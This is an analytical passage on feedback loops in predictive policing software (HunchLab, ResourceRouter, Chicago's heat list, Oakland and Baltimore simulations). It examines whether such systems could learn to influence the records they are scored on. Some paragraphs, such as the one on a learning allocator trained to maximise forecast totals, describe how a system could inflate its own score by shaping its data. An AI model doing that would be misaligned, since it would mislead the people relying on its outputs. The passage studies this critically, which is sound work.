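In an independent trial of HunchLab in Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In one group, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call. In another, a marked car patrolled those areas, and in a third, an unmarked car did. The fourth group policed as usual, without the software. The researchers reported 31 per cent less property crime with the marked cars, but CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates the experiment "No Effects", on the basis of this one study.

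These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The forecast areas were so small that few crimes happened in them, and even a large percentage change could be due to chance. The trial also compared patrols in HunchLab's areas with ordinary policing, not with patrols in areas picked by an analyst. A clear success would therefore have shown that patrolling forecast areas works, but not that the forecasts were better than an analyst's.

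Azavea itself told the NYPD that the effect of such tools on crime is very difficult to prove, because so much depends on how a department uses them.

In *Policing and Management*, Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022) studied new support centres that Chicago's police set up in some districts from early 2017. As part of the programme, the department adopted a forecasting tool that randomised which high-crime areas it showed to officers. The tool was probably HunchLab, since Chicago was by then, or soon became, HunchLab's biggest customer. Shootings and violent felonies fell by 21 per cent in the first three months, but the districts also got crime analysts, cameras and new management routines, so the fall can't be attributed to the tool.

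A program would need this kind of random display to learn how patrols affect crime. Patrols normally go where crime is high, so in ordinary data more patrolling goes together with more crime, even when the patrols reduce it. If the map shows officers one of two similar areas, chosen at random, a later difference in crime between them is much better evidence of an effect. Kapustin and colleagues used the randomisation to measure how closely each district followed the tool, and found that this varied. They don't describe the tool itself learning from the randomisation.

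### The sale, and ResourceRouter

In October 2018 Azavea sold HunchLab to ShotSpotter, now SoundThinking. Azavea's founder wrote in a blog post that winning Chicago as a customer had shown the product's potential, but growth would take a major investment in sales and marketing, and Azavea didn't have the capital. He did not want to bring outside investors into the whole company to fund a small part of it, and few investors were interested in a separate HunchLab company. He also thought Azavea's four software products were too many to support at once.

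He was also uneasy about the field. He wrote that the United States arrests too many people, and that Azavea had set itself guidelines for HunchLab: to forecast places instead of people, use no data about individuals, and rely on crimes the public reports instead of those police find through their own activity.

Azavea's sales material doesn't entirely fit these guidelines. Both the 2014 guide and the answers to the NYPD list the whereabouts of known offenders among the data the forecaster could use. The founder says no customer asked to use personal data, so this option may never have been used in practice. Heffner's slides also include results for trespassing and drunk driving, so a drunk-driving model existed, at least as a demonstration. Drunk driving in particular tends to enter the records because an officer stopped a driver, so patrols could easily have fulfilled the model's forecasts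 by stopping drivers in the areas it flagged.

ShotSpotter renamed HunchLab to Missions. Its successor is ResourceRouter, which also took in Geolitica's customers when Geolitica closed. SoundThinking's *A Citizen's Guide to ResourceRouter* (2021, updated 2023) describes a more restrained system than HunchLab. The guide is a marketing document, and what follows is the company's own account.

ResourceRouter still uses machine learning to forecast crime and turns the forecasts into patrol areas that change every shift. An officer who enters an area sees the main crime risks and recent incidents there, then picks from a list of tactics that do not involve enforcement, such as reminding people to lock their cars. After 15 minutes, a timer alerts the officer to move on. SoundThinking bases this timing on research suggesting that visits of 10 to 15 minutes deter the most crime for the time spent.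 A patrol meter shows whether the area has had its recommended number of visits.

SoundThinking claims that the timer and the meter together significantly reduce over-policing, but it gives no measurements. Both are advisory, because the guide describes nothing that would stop an officer from staying for an hour. If officers comply, the limits reduce the number of incidents that patrols themselves add to the retraining data. Suppose an officer comes across one offence in every five hours of patrol. A car that stays in an area for an eight-hour shift adds 1.6 discovered incidents to the records on average, while three 15-minute visits add 0.15.

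ResourceRouter would not use most of those incidents anyway. It leaves out arrests, drug use, vandalism, traffic stops and other minor offences, and forecasts only crimes that residents usually report, such as burglary, robbery and car theft, along with homicide and gunfire. Where a city has the company's gunshot sensors, the software also uses their detections, which don't depend on an officer being nearby. The guide says that the software uses no demographic data, but its list of sources includes a census survey of "demographic characteristics such as population density and vehicle density".

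Robinson and Koepke (2016), in *Stuck in a Pattern*, a report for Upturn, complained that predictive policing systems measure success by recorded crime and don't appear to track what officers do. ResourceRouter now records which areas officers visit, how long they stay, and which tactics they choose. SoundThinking says this information goes into reports for commanders, but doesn't say that the software uses it to choose the next patrol. ResourceRouter therefore seems to list tactics for officers and log what they do, rather than learn tactics from outcomes, which was the idea behind Advisor. Independent evaluations of ResourceRouter are hard to find.

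### The forecaster and the allocator against the five conditions

The forecaster influences patrols only through the allocator, which can reverse its ranking, as the mall example shows. However, those patrols can affect the data used to score the forecaster. Once a department has followed HunchLab's missions for three months, the missions could have changed the records for all 90 held-back days.

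That favors any version similar to the one in use, if officers have been finding extra crime where the current version sent them. But the program compares all its versions on the same past days, and none of them directs patrols during the test. So no version can improve its score by changing the records, the way a learner could in Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. Azavea also told the NYPD that missions can't be scored fairly while officers are acting on them.

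Azavea built HunchLab's model to predict crime today and tomorrow, not several weeks ahead. This forecast range is not a planning horizon, because the model, like PredPol, isn't rewarded for the effects of its forecasts, even on the same night.

HunchLab could have learned more than PredPol about how patrols relate to later crime records. Azavea listed historic GPS data on police cars as a possible input, and HunchLab's decision trees could have used it to pick up a link, but Heffner's slides mark the input as "pending". Even with this data, the forecaster would only have made better predictions for a given pattern of patrols, since it doesn't choose the pattern. It is also unclear whether extra records would improve HunchLab's scores, because they can raise the share of crime in the top-ranked cells while worsening the average squared error, and HunchLab calculates both.

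The allocator is nearly the opposite case. Where officers follow their missions, it has as much control as any software in this field. But it has no live score, because its rule doesn't change with the results, and the other conditions can't be applied without a score.

A developer could easily give a learning allocator a bad objective. In the example, the three chosen missions have a combined value of 0.56 points, counting Station's two hours. A developer might train an allocator to maximize this total over a year, reasoning that a high total means patrols are going where they are needed. Training would then favor any deployment that raised later forecasts, including one that did so by filling the records with discovered incidents. The fixed rule uses the same total but does not favor such deployments, because it takes tonight's forecasts as given and is not adjusted according to how its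 choices affect tomorrow's.

If Advisor had run, it would have combined a live score, deliberate experiments and some control over what officers did. But it would have needed a lot of data to compare tactics. Azavea's example of a forecast for one cell is 0.05 burglaries. If burglaries averaged 0.05 per mission with one tactic and 0.04 with a better one, a conventional test would need about 7,000 missions with each tactic to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A city with ten burglary missions a day, split equally among three tactics, would take nearly six years to run that many.

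The direction of Advisor's learning probably wouldn't have matched the thought experiment either. A department that wants fewer burglaries would presumably count a mission as successful if few burglaries followed, so Advisor would have learned to favour tactics that lowered the number of recorded burglaries. That number can fall because fewer burglaries happen or because fewer residents report them. If the leaflets had encouraged people to report break-ins, Advisor could have learned to stop recommending leaflets.

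## Chicago's Strategic Subject List: scoring people instead of places

Between 2012 and 2019 the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List, which officers called the heat list, ranked people by their risk of being involved in gun violence. A person and their neighbours can react to police attention in ways a square on a map can't, so a forecast about a person can affect the outcome it predicts in more ways than a forecast about a place can.

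### How the list worked

A research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores from police data without names, and the department then matched the scores to people. The first version built on research showing that homicide victims tended to have been arrested with other homicide victims. It used only two numbers, a person's first-degree and second-degree links to people who had been killed, according to *Predictions put into practice*, a RAND Corporation evaluation (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016).

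Suppose the police arrest Ann and Ben together, and somebody later kills Ben. Ann then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. Carl, whom the police once arrested with Ann but never with Ben, has a second-degree link. The program added up each person's links over the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which each additional link added more risk than the last. For some people with many links, the curve gave odds of being killed thousands of times higher than the general public's. The evaluators suspected that the shape of the curve produced these scores, which the program reported as "500+".

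The department planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or higher, which would have made at least 440 names. But staff also reviewed the list by hand, and the version that went out on 26 March 2013 had 426.

Later versions scored far more people and relied mainly on each person's own record. The table draws on the RAND evaluation and the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

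| | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Being killed | Being the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months | Same as Version 5 |
| Inputs | Links to homicide victims through shared arrests | Times shot; times a victim of serious assault; arrests for violence, weapons and drugs; gang affiliation; age at latest arrest; trend in involvement in crime | Same as Version 5, without drug arrests and gang affiliation |
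| People covered | 426 on the list | 399,412 with a score in July 2018 | 313,513 with a risk tier in March 2019 |

Versions 5 and 6 covered everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, including people whose only arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour. Gunshot victims with no arrest got no score, because the department had identification numbers for arrestees but not for victims.

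The Chicago Police Department claimed in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) that Version 5 was more than three times as accurate as Version 1, and that it did not use race, gender, neighbourhood or which gang a person belonged to. But the inspector general listed gang affiliation as an input, so Version 5 may have counted whether someone was in a gang but not which one.

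### Robert McDaniel

In mid-2013 two police officers, a neighbour who worked with them and a fourth man visited Robert McDaniel at his grandmother's house in Austin, on Chicago's West Side. According to The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021), the main source for what followed, he was in his early twenties and had been arrested for marijuana offences and street gambling but never for violence. The visitors told him that an algorithm rated him more likely than 99.9 per cent of Chicagoans to shoot someone or be shot. They offered help finding work and warned that the police would be watching him.

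According to Knight Science Journalism's summary of a Chicago Tribune story, a police commander told McDaniel that his best friend had been killed and that the same could happen to him. If the police had ever arrested the two together, the friend's death would have counted towards McDaniel's score.

McDaniel says that officers then began hanging around the shop where he worked and questioning his managers. One day they had the owner open a safe, found a little marijuana in it, and charged McDaniel with possession. His neighbours had seen the police visit him and leave without arresting him, and some decided he was an informant. A documentary crew that came to film him made the suspicion worse. Some men from the neighbourhood asked him whether he was a snitch, and soon afterwards someone shot him in the knee from a passing car. In August 2020, nine months after the programme ended, two gunmen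 shot him again in an alley near his home.

McDaniel thinks the forecast came true because the police acted on it, and he may be right. But The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police records, partly because McDaniel did not remember the date, and the department declined to comment on his case. The second shooting is on video, but the video can't show the gunmen's motive. McDaniel also lived in a neighbourhood with about a tenth of the city's homicides, so someone might have shot him even if the police had never called.

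His visit was also unusual, because only one of the 22 districts made formal visits of this kind during the first year, and it had less than 5 per cent of the people on the list. Saunders and colleagues learned from interviews that commanders elsewhere sent officers to contact listed people, told officers to approach any they noticed, or did both. The department's leaders gave little guidance. In more than two thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers watched at the department's management meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

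The department later extended the visits to every district. In March 2015, it also began noting scores in arrest reports. A high score was one of ten criteria commanders could use to select people for a programme of tougher prosecution.

### What RAND found

RAND could not run an experiment because the department would not choose at random whom to list. Instead, the researchers compared listed people with similar people who were not listed. This was possible because the department had been inconsistent. Some people with high scores had stayed off the list because staff left them out or because they lived in a district with many high scorers. The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave each a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that someone with that person's record would have been listed. A person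 with *p* = 0.5 got a weight of 1, and a person with *p* = 0.1 got 0.11. After weighting, the comparison group was equivalent to about 273 people. It closely resembled the listed group on everything except the risk score and the number of second-degree links, which the researchers adjusted for separately.

Over the following year, listed people were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list. Monthly homicides fell after the list came out, but they had begun to fall months earlier, and the researchers found similar drops when they pretended the list had started on earlier dates.

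Of the study's five measures of gun violence, only arrests for shootings differed significantly between people on the list and the matched group. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but only nine of them and five people in the matched group were arrested. With so few arrests and five measures tested, the difference could be due to chance.

If the effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The attention might have provoked listed people into shooting someone, or the police might have become more likely to arrest them for shootings that would have happened anyway. Saunders and colleagues tried to separate these by checking when the shootings took place, since the list could not have provoked a shooting before it existed. They had dates for only five of the nine arrests. Four of those five shootings (80 per cent) happened after the list was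 introduced, compared with 88 per cent in the unweighted comparison group. This gives no sign of provocation, but five cases are too few to show it reliably.

The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The researchers found this plausible. It also fits their finding that the extra police contact did not account for the extra shooting arrests, because a detective can pick a name off a list without having met the person.

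In its 2016 reply, the Chicago Police Department correctly objected that RAND had studied an early version of the visits and had not tested the model's accuracy. But the inspector general later found that neither RAND nor the department had evaluated Versions 2 to 5, so the department had no comparable evidence that its improved model was any better at preventing violence.

### From contact to arrest to the next score

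The feedback loop for a list of people starts when a high score brings police contact. The contact leads to an arrest, and the arrest raises the person's next score.

The evidence is best for the first step. In the year after the list came out, 77 per cent of listed people had at least one contact card, the form on which officers record a street encounter. RAND reports that listed people were about 50 per cent more likely to have one than comparable people. If that figure is an odds ratio, as is usual in this kind of analysis, about 69 per cent of the comparable people had one. Some of the gap could be because officers recorded more of their encounters with listed people, since officers whose commanders had told them to contact these people had more reason to fill in a card.

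The evidence for the second step is weaker. The police arrested 60 per cent of listed people during the year, but chance could explain the small difference from the comparison group. McDaniel's marijuana charge, a discovered incident, illustrates what the step would look like.

Whether an arrest raised the next score depended on the version. In Version 1, the marijuana charge could not have affected McDaniel's score unless the police had arrested somebody with him whose links counted. Version 5 included drug arrests, so the charge could have affected his score in that version. Any new arrest also meant a person would be scored for another four years. Age worked against the loop, because the model gave younger people higher scores and used their age at the latest arrest, which rose with each new arrest.

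The program treated arrests the same whether they ended in a conviction, an acquittal or no charges. The Chicago Office of Inspector General pointed out that people could therefore have higher scores because of offences that no court had found they committed. Under the department's rules, someone who had received a visit because of their score could also face harsher charges if they were later arrested.

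In the last version, an arrest that raised one man's score may also have raised his associates' scores. *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a set of 2024 workshop slides by Hollywood, one of the RAND evaluators, describes an adjustment that gave similar scores to people whom the police had often arrested together.

In practice the loop can't have run many times. The list didn't change during the year RAND studied, and the department did not update anyone's score between August 2016 and January 2019, so an arrest in 2017 could not raise a score that year or the next. Retraining requires someone to rerun the program, which Chicago did every few months or years, while PredPol did it every morning.

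### A change in the record or a change in behaviour

Police contact could make a forecast look accurate without changing anyone's behavior. Version 5 predicted who would be a victim or an offender in a shooting, but police can usually record an offender only after identifying a suspect. Suppose ten listed and ten unlisted people each shoot someone. If detectives check the list first and solve six of the shootings by listed people but only three of the others, the listed people will look twice as violent in the records.

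RAND's result on shooting arrests is probably of this kind, if it isn't due to chance. The evidence for a change in behaviour is weaker. McDaniel describes one, though mainly in his neighbours. RAND found no rise in victimisation among listed people as a group, but only three homicide victims in the study were on the list, so it could easily have missed an effect on a handful of people.

Upturn argued that arrest rates and detected crime could not show what the heat list was doing, and suggested using victim surveys and hospital data on gunshot wounds. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) took a similar approach to forecasting, training a model on records of almost 644,000 people in Chicago to predict only who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13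 per cent were shot, about 130 times the average rate in the city. The makers of the heat list claimed that 29 per cent of their top 400 became involved in gun violence over 18 months, but that figure isn't comparable because it also counts suspected shooters.

Watching someone more closely can lead police to make more arrests, but it can't add gunshot wounds. Heller and colleagues' model still uses arrests as inputs, so extra attention might raise a person's predicted risk, but it would do much less to make the prediction look correct.

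### Why Chicago stopped, and where scores for people remain

The department told the inspector general in August 2019 that it would end the programme, and did so on 1 November. Federal grants of $3.8 million had paid for the models, and the grant period ended in September. The department had no plan to fund the work afterwards, and it had not obtained the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so it could not have continued alone.

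The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found many problems with the programme while it ran. Scores were out of date, and some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. All officers could see the scores, but few had been trained to interpret them. One commander thought that about 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's own data listed 16 per cent as gang members.

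By 2024 Hollywood judged, partly from a web search, that person-based predictive policing had a "near zero" presence in actual operations. He describes two other American programmes, both of which used simpler methods than Chicago's. Los Angeles selected "chronic offenders" by their police contacts and criminal history, and told officers to look out for them and arrest them when warranted. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave people points for arrests and for being suspects, and reduced the total with age and with time since the last arrest. Deputies delivered letters to those selected, and the Tampa Bay Times reported cases of harassment. In both programmes, police contact could count directly towards the next selection without any machine learning.

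Scores for people are much more common after a conviction. The probation service in England and Wales has long used the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, which estimates from age, sex and criminal record how likely someone is to reoffend within one or two years. It counts a new offence only if it leads to a formal sanction such as a conviction or caution. Probation staff can use the score when deciding how to supervise someone. Researchers have revised the formula, with years between versions, so supervision can slowly affect the records used for the next one. But a bad outcome doesn't automatically change the formula, and the formula doesn't assign people to closer supervision to test the effect.

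### Eighteen months ahead is not a plan for eighteen months

The heat list forecast events up to 18 months away, but like PredPol, it had no long planning horizon. The 18 months were only the period that a forecast covered. Similarly, a life insurer's tables may estimate someone's chance of dying within 30 years without containing a 30-year plan.

In August 2016, developers could fit a model with an 18-month window by taking each person's record as of February 2015 and checking who became involved in a shooting over the next 18 months. As with PredPol, the fitting takes those outcomes as given, so the planning horizon would be zero even with a ten-year window.

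The planning horizon can also be longer than the period a forecast covers. If a vendor keeps whichever nightly forecaster had the best annual hit rate, a one-night forecast has a planning horizon of a year.

The heat list would have had a planning horizon of 18 months only if the department had issued lists from competing versions, let officers act on them, waited 18 months, and kept the version whose list included the most people involved in shootings. There is no sign that it did this. People did replace one version with another and claim that the new one was more accurate. But if they compared versions on the same past records, as HunchLab did, no version could have scored better by changing those records.

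The list had some control over policing because it increased police contact, but commanders mostly decided what to do with the names. Its effects could feed back into its scores only in a limited way, since later versions could learn from records that earlier ones had affected.

The effect of listing someone was hard to learn. None of the listed inputs in Versions 5 and 6 measured how closely the police had been watching someone, so the model couldn't distinguish a person who had become more dangerous from one whom officers had started to follow. The effect would have been hard to detect even through the competition between versions. If RAND's comparison of nine arrests against five is taken at face value, listing 426 people produced four extra shooting arrests, or about one percentage point. Detecting a rise from 29 to 30 per cent in the share of correct forecasts would take about 33,000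 people per version in a conventional test, or more than 80 lists of 400 people, each with an 18-month wait.

The list comes closer to the thought experiment on direction than PredPol does. If its makers judged Version 5 by the share of high-scoring people who became involved in shootings, then an arrest for a shooting or a bullet wound counted as a success, and a visit that persuaded someone to leave a gang and stay safe counted as an error. By that measure, the first shooting McDaniel describes would have improved the program's results if it had entered the records in time, even though the department had sent people to his door to prevent it.

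## The Oakland simulations: how retraining produces a feedback loop without a goal

PredPol, HunchLab and Chicago's heat list all learned from records that earlier policing had influenced. The extent of such a feedback loop is hard to measure in a real city because nobody has a complete list of offences to compare with the police records. Researchers have therefore simulated it, often with PredPol's published formula and data from Oakland, California.

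### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) needed an estimate of crime that didn't come from the police. They chose illegal drug use because people report it in a national health survey. They applied the survey responses to a synthetic population, a made-up set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, as elsewhere.

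Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square of the map. It mostly flagged areas that already had disproportionately many records given their estimated drug use. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

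The first simulation assumed that extra patrols discover no extra crime, so it could not produce a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac therefore ran a second simulation, in which they added 20 per cent to the crimes observed in every flagged square and included the additions in the data for the following days. They reasoned that officers under pressure to be productive might look for arrests wherever the program sent them. Compared with the run without additions, the program's forecasts for flagged squares rose further and further above its forecasts for other squares.

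The simulation shows the direction of the effect better than its size. In a square with one recorded crime every ten days, the rule in the original article adds one crime every 50 days. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, instead describes the rule as a 20 per cent chance each day that officers discover additional crime in a flagged square, which could add one every five days. No one can check the result against events in Oakland either, because the police there had turned down predictive policing, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported.

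### An urn with two colours of ball

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to something simple enough for proofs. Their model is an urn, a standard device in probability theory:

1. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every past record of crime in A and a black ball for every record in B.
2. Each day, somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball sends the officer to A, and a black ball sends the officer to B.
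3. If the officer discovers an offence, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The area without an officer adds no balls that day.

The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. Ensign and colleagues make this easy to achieve by assuming that officers discover crime at each area's true rate.

Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates. In the long run, the share of patrols that goes to A settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the share will almost certainly settle within about five points of 62 per cent. In this case the loop on average preserves the initial imbalance, and no amount of new data reveals that the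 areas have equal crime rates.

If the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually gets almost all the patrols. When a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance, B's share of patrols tends to 100 per cent with probability 1. Each visit to B adds more balls to the urn on average, which makes later visits to B more likely, and those visits add more balls.

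The proof shows where the urn ends up but not how quickly, and the process can be extremely slow. Suppose the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and the officer makes one visit a day. On the average path, B's share takes about 370 years to reach 60 per cent and several times the age of the universe to reach 90 per cent. It grows faster if the difference in crime rates is bigger, as it does if the memory is shorter, because each new discovery then counts for more.

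Ensign and colleagues included both in a simulation based on Lum and Isaac's data. They compared the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents, which they named Top1 and Top2. The starting balls were the past records, 609 for Top1 and 379 for Top2. The estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so Top1 should have received 3.69 / 6.51, or 56.7 per cent, of the patrols. Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, to represent PredPol's use of only recent data for training. When only discovered incidents counted, the simulation converged on sending 100 per cent of patrols to Top1.

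### Adding the crimes that residents report

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so reported incidents should weaken the loop. Ensign and colleagues tested this by giving reported and discovered incidents equal weight, with each kind adding half as many balls as before.

The result follows from a short calculation. On a day when the officer is in Top1, the urn gains an average of 3.69 Top1 balls, half from discoveries and half from reports, and 1.41 Top2 balls from reports alone. On a day when the officer is in Top2, it gains 1.845 Top1 balls and 2.82 Top2 balls. Let *x* be Top1's share of the balls, which is also its share of the patrols. The urn settles when Top1's share of the new balls is the same as its share of the old ones:

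*x* = (3.69*x* + 1.845(1 − *x*)) / (4.665 + 0.435*x*)

The bottom line is the average number of balls of both colours added in a day. Rearranging gives

0.435*x*² + 2.82*x* − 1.845 = 0

and the positive root is 0.599. So Top1 gets 59.9 per cent of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7. The error is real, but it is a long way from 100 per cent.

The overestimate is probably even smaller for most crimes. Discoveries make up about a third of the new records in this example, but *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), in a review of earlier research, states that police on the scene make only about 6 per cent of crime reports, and victims or witnesses about 80 per cent. If discoveries make up 6 per cent of the records in the urn, the same calculation gives Top1 57.1 per cent, less than half a point too much. Drug possession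 is an exception because it seldom has a victim who would call the police.

### PredPol in the same test, and a repair

Ensign and colleagues also ran the test on PredPol itself, using Lum and Isaac's version of the program. Each simulated day, the program trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and forecast a crime rate for each of the two areas. The simulation then sent the officer to one area at random, with probability proportional to its forecast. They ran 300 simulations of one year each.

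Over a year of retraining, the share of patrols PredPol sent to Top1 varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct level. Adding reported incidents did not fix this. The result supports a weaker conclusion than the urn does, because PredPol did not reliably send all patrols to the busier area.

The repair is to discard some of the discovered incidents before they enter PredPol, with a larger share discarded from areas that officers visit more often. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the department keeps each discovered incident from A with a probability of 10 per cent, and each one from B with a probability of 90 per cent. If the areas have equal crime, officers make nine discoveries in A for every one in B, and the filter leaves an average of 0.9 from each. Reported incidents go in unfiltered, since they don't depend on the patrols in this model.

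With the filter, the urn converged on the correct share, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated widely around it. The police can apply the filter without access to the program's internal workings, but they must know which records came from patrols. The filter also wastes data, discarding 82 per cent of the discoveries in the example with equal crime. A department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as survey researchers give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Neither method helps with an area that officers never visit, because there are no discoveries there to keep or reweight.

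### What the simulations assume

PredPol's makers objected that the company did not offer forecasts of drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked. She and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare police records with a health survey, and they intended the argument to apply to any program that learns from unadjusted police records. Isaac also cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist, pitching the program to the San Francisco police, listed drug crime among the crimes it could predict.

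The objection still matters for the strength of the loop, because the Los Angeles forecasts covered crimes that patrols seldom discover themselves. Lum is right that a loop can start from any kind of record, but its strength depends on how many of those records exist only because an officer was there.

Ensign and colleagues also assume that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, wherever the police go. They acknowledge that reporting actually varies by area and type of crime, and that their repair might fail as a result. Police activity can also raise or lower reporting. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 per cent rise in officers per head went with a 1.54 per cent rise in the reporting rate for household larceny. He also cites an estimate that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers there beat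 Frank Jude. If patrols raised reporting, they would add reported incidents as well as discovered ones, making the loop stronger than in the urn model. Heavy-handed policing that discouraged calls would weaken the loop by lowering an area's recorded crime.

Finally, patrols in these simulations change only what the police find out. They never deter or provoke an offence, so the simulations leave out deterrence, which is why departments send patrols.

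### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The closest thing to a field test is the Los Angeles trial of PredPol's maps against an analyst's. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the arrests under the two kinds of map. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

When the program chose the boxes on the maps, neither the racial make-up of the people arrested nor the total number of arrests in each division changed significantly. Inside the boxes, however, the police made about twice as many arrests as when the program had not chosen them. The table adjusts North Hollywood's figures for the program's boxes because officers there used the program's map on fewer days.

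| Division | Arrests in the analyst's boxes | Arrests in the program's boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, program's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the program's accuracy. More crime happened in its boxes, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the count of recorded crimes can include offences that patrolling officers discovered. Officers also patrolled both kinds of box, so the comparison can't show how many arrests patrolling adds to a street.

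Even if patrols produced the extra arrests, the program could not learn from most of them. It trained on reported burglaries and vehicle crimes, while the study counted arrests for every kind of offence, so an arrest for drug possession in a box had no effect on the next day's forecast. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a loop may exist for reported crime, but argue that it would send officers back to places where residents call for help. They are more pessimistic about programs that learn from arrests or from offences that officers have discretion to pursue. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, avoided some of this difficulty by using offences whose reporting depends less on police presence.

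None of this shows what years of retraining would do. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the arrest study didn't look at how patrols concentrate over long use.

### Later simulations

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting from the city's real crime records. They compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot spots policing, which they represented by smoothing crime records from either the past month or the past year or more into a density map. They tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from residents, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

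PredPol's patrols became more unevenly distributed among neighbourhoods in all eight settings. Patrols based on the one-month map did so in six settings, and those based on the longer map in three. So less sophisticated methods can produce the loop too, though using a longer crime history seems to slow it down. On average, officers detected the largest share of all crimes with PredPol in seven settings, but that share declined over the 300 days in five of the eight.

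The loop was also less steady than in the urn model. Real crime patterns shifted during the year, and residents' reports could draw patrols towards a new area before the patrols concentrated again. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it was trained on all crimes.

The real feedback loop in Baltimore is probably much weaker than the simulated one. In the simulation, a single officer in a neighbourhood has a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime, and three officers detect 87.5 per cent of crimes. No police force has detection rates close to these. Like the Oakland studies, the simulation also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime.

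*A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) describes a cleaner test. According to Semsar and colleagues, Chapman's team ran PredPol's algorithm on made-up crimes scattered at random, and hotspots appeared within 48 simulated days. When they removed the feedback from patrols, no hotspots formed. This is good evidence that the feedback loop can create a pattern where none exists. How much of the pattern comes from the algorithm is less clear, because the simulated police could cover only ten areas at a time and would have concentrated somewhere anyway.

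Bias can also arise without a feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá, by Akpinar and colleagues, that included no patrols. Its forecasts still flagged too few places in districts where victims seldom reported crimes.

### Why the loop is no evidence of an agent

The urn model has no score. The ball drawn determines where the officer goes, any crime discovered there adds a ball, and the next draw comes from the updated urn. PredPol is fitted using a training score, but the fitting treats the existing records as fixed. No step in either simulation compares deployments by their effect on a score.

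Suppose an agent could station the officer permanently in Top1 or Top2 and wanted to minimize the average squared error of its daily forecasts, counting only discovered incidents. If incidents arrive at random, the smallest possible error equals the daily rate, which is 3.69 in Top1 and 2.82 in Top2. The agent would choose Top2, the quieter area, whereas the urn model ends up sending the officer to Top1.

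An agent rewarded for the number of discoveries would choose Top1, as the urn does, so we couldn't tell the two apart from the patrols alone, but we could if crime changed. Suppose crime in Top2 rises to ten incidents a day after the urn has lost its last Top2 ball. An agent that occasionally tried other deployments would discover the increase and move the officer, while the urn would keep sending the officer to Top1 forever.

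By then the forecasts are also badly wrong about crime, putting all of it in Top1 when the true share is 56.7 per cent. They still match the records perfectly, because the only officer is in Top1 and nobody else is recording anything. A department that checked its forecasts against those records would think the program had improved. But the drift produces the match and isn't caused by it, since the urn would behave the same way if nobody checked. In Baltimore, PredPol's patrols kept concentrating even in the settings where its accuracy fell. Lum makes a related point about Oakland, writing that any reasonable machine learning model would have produced very similar predictions from the same data.

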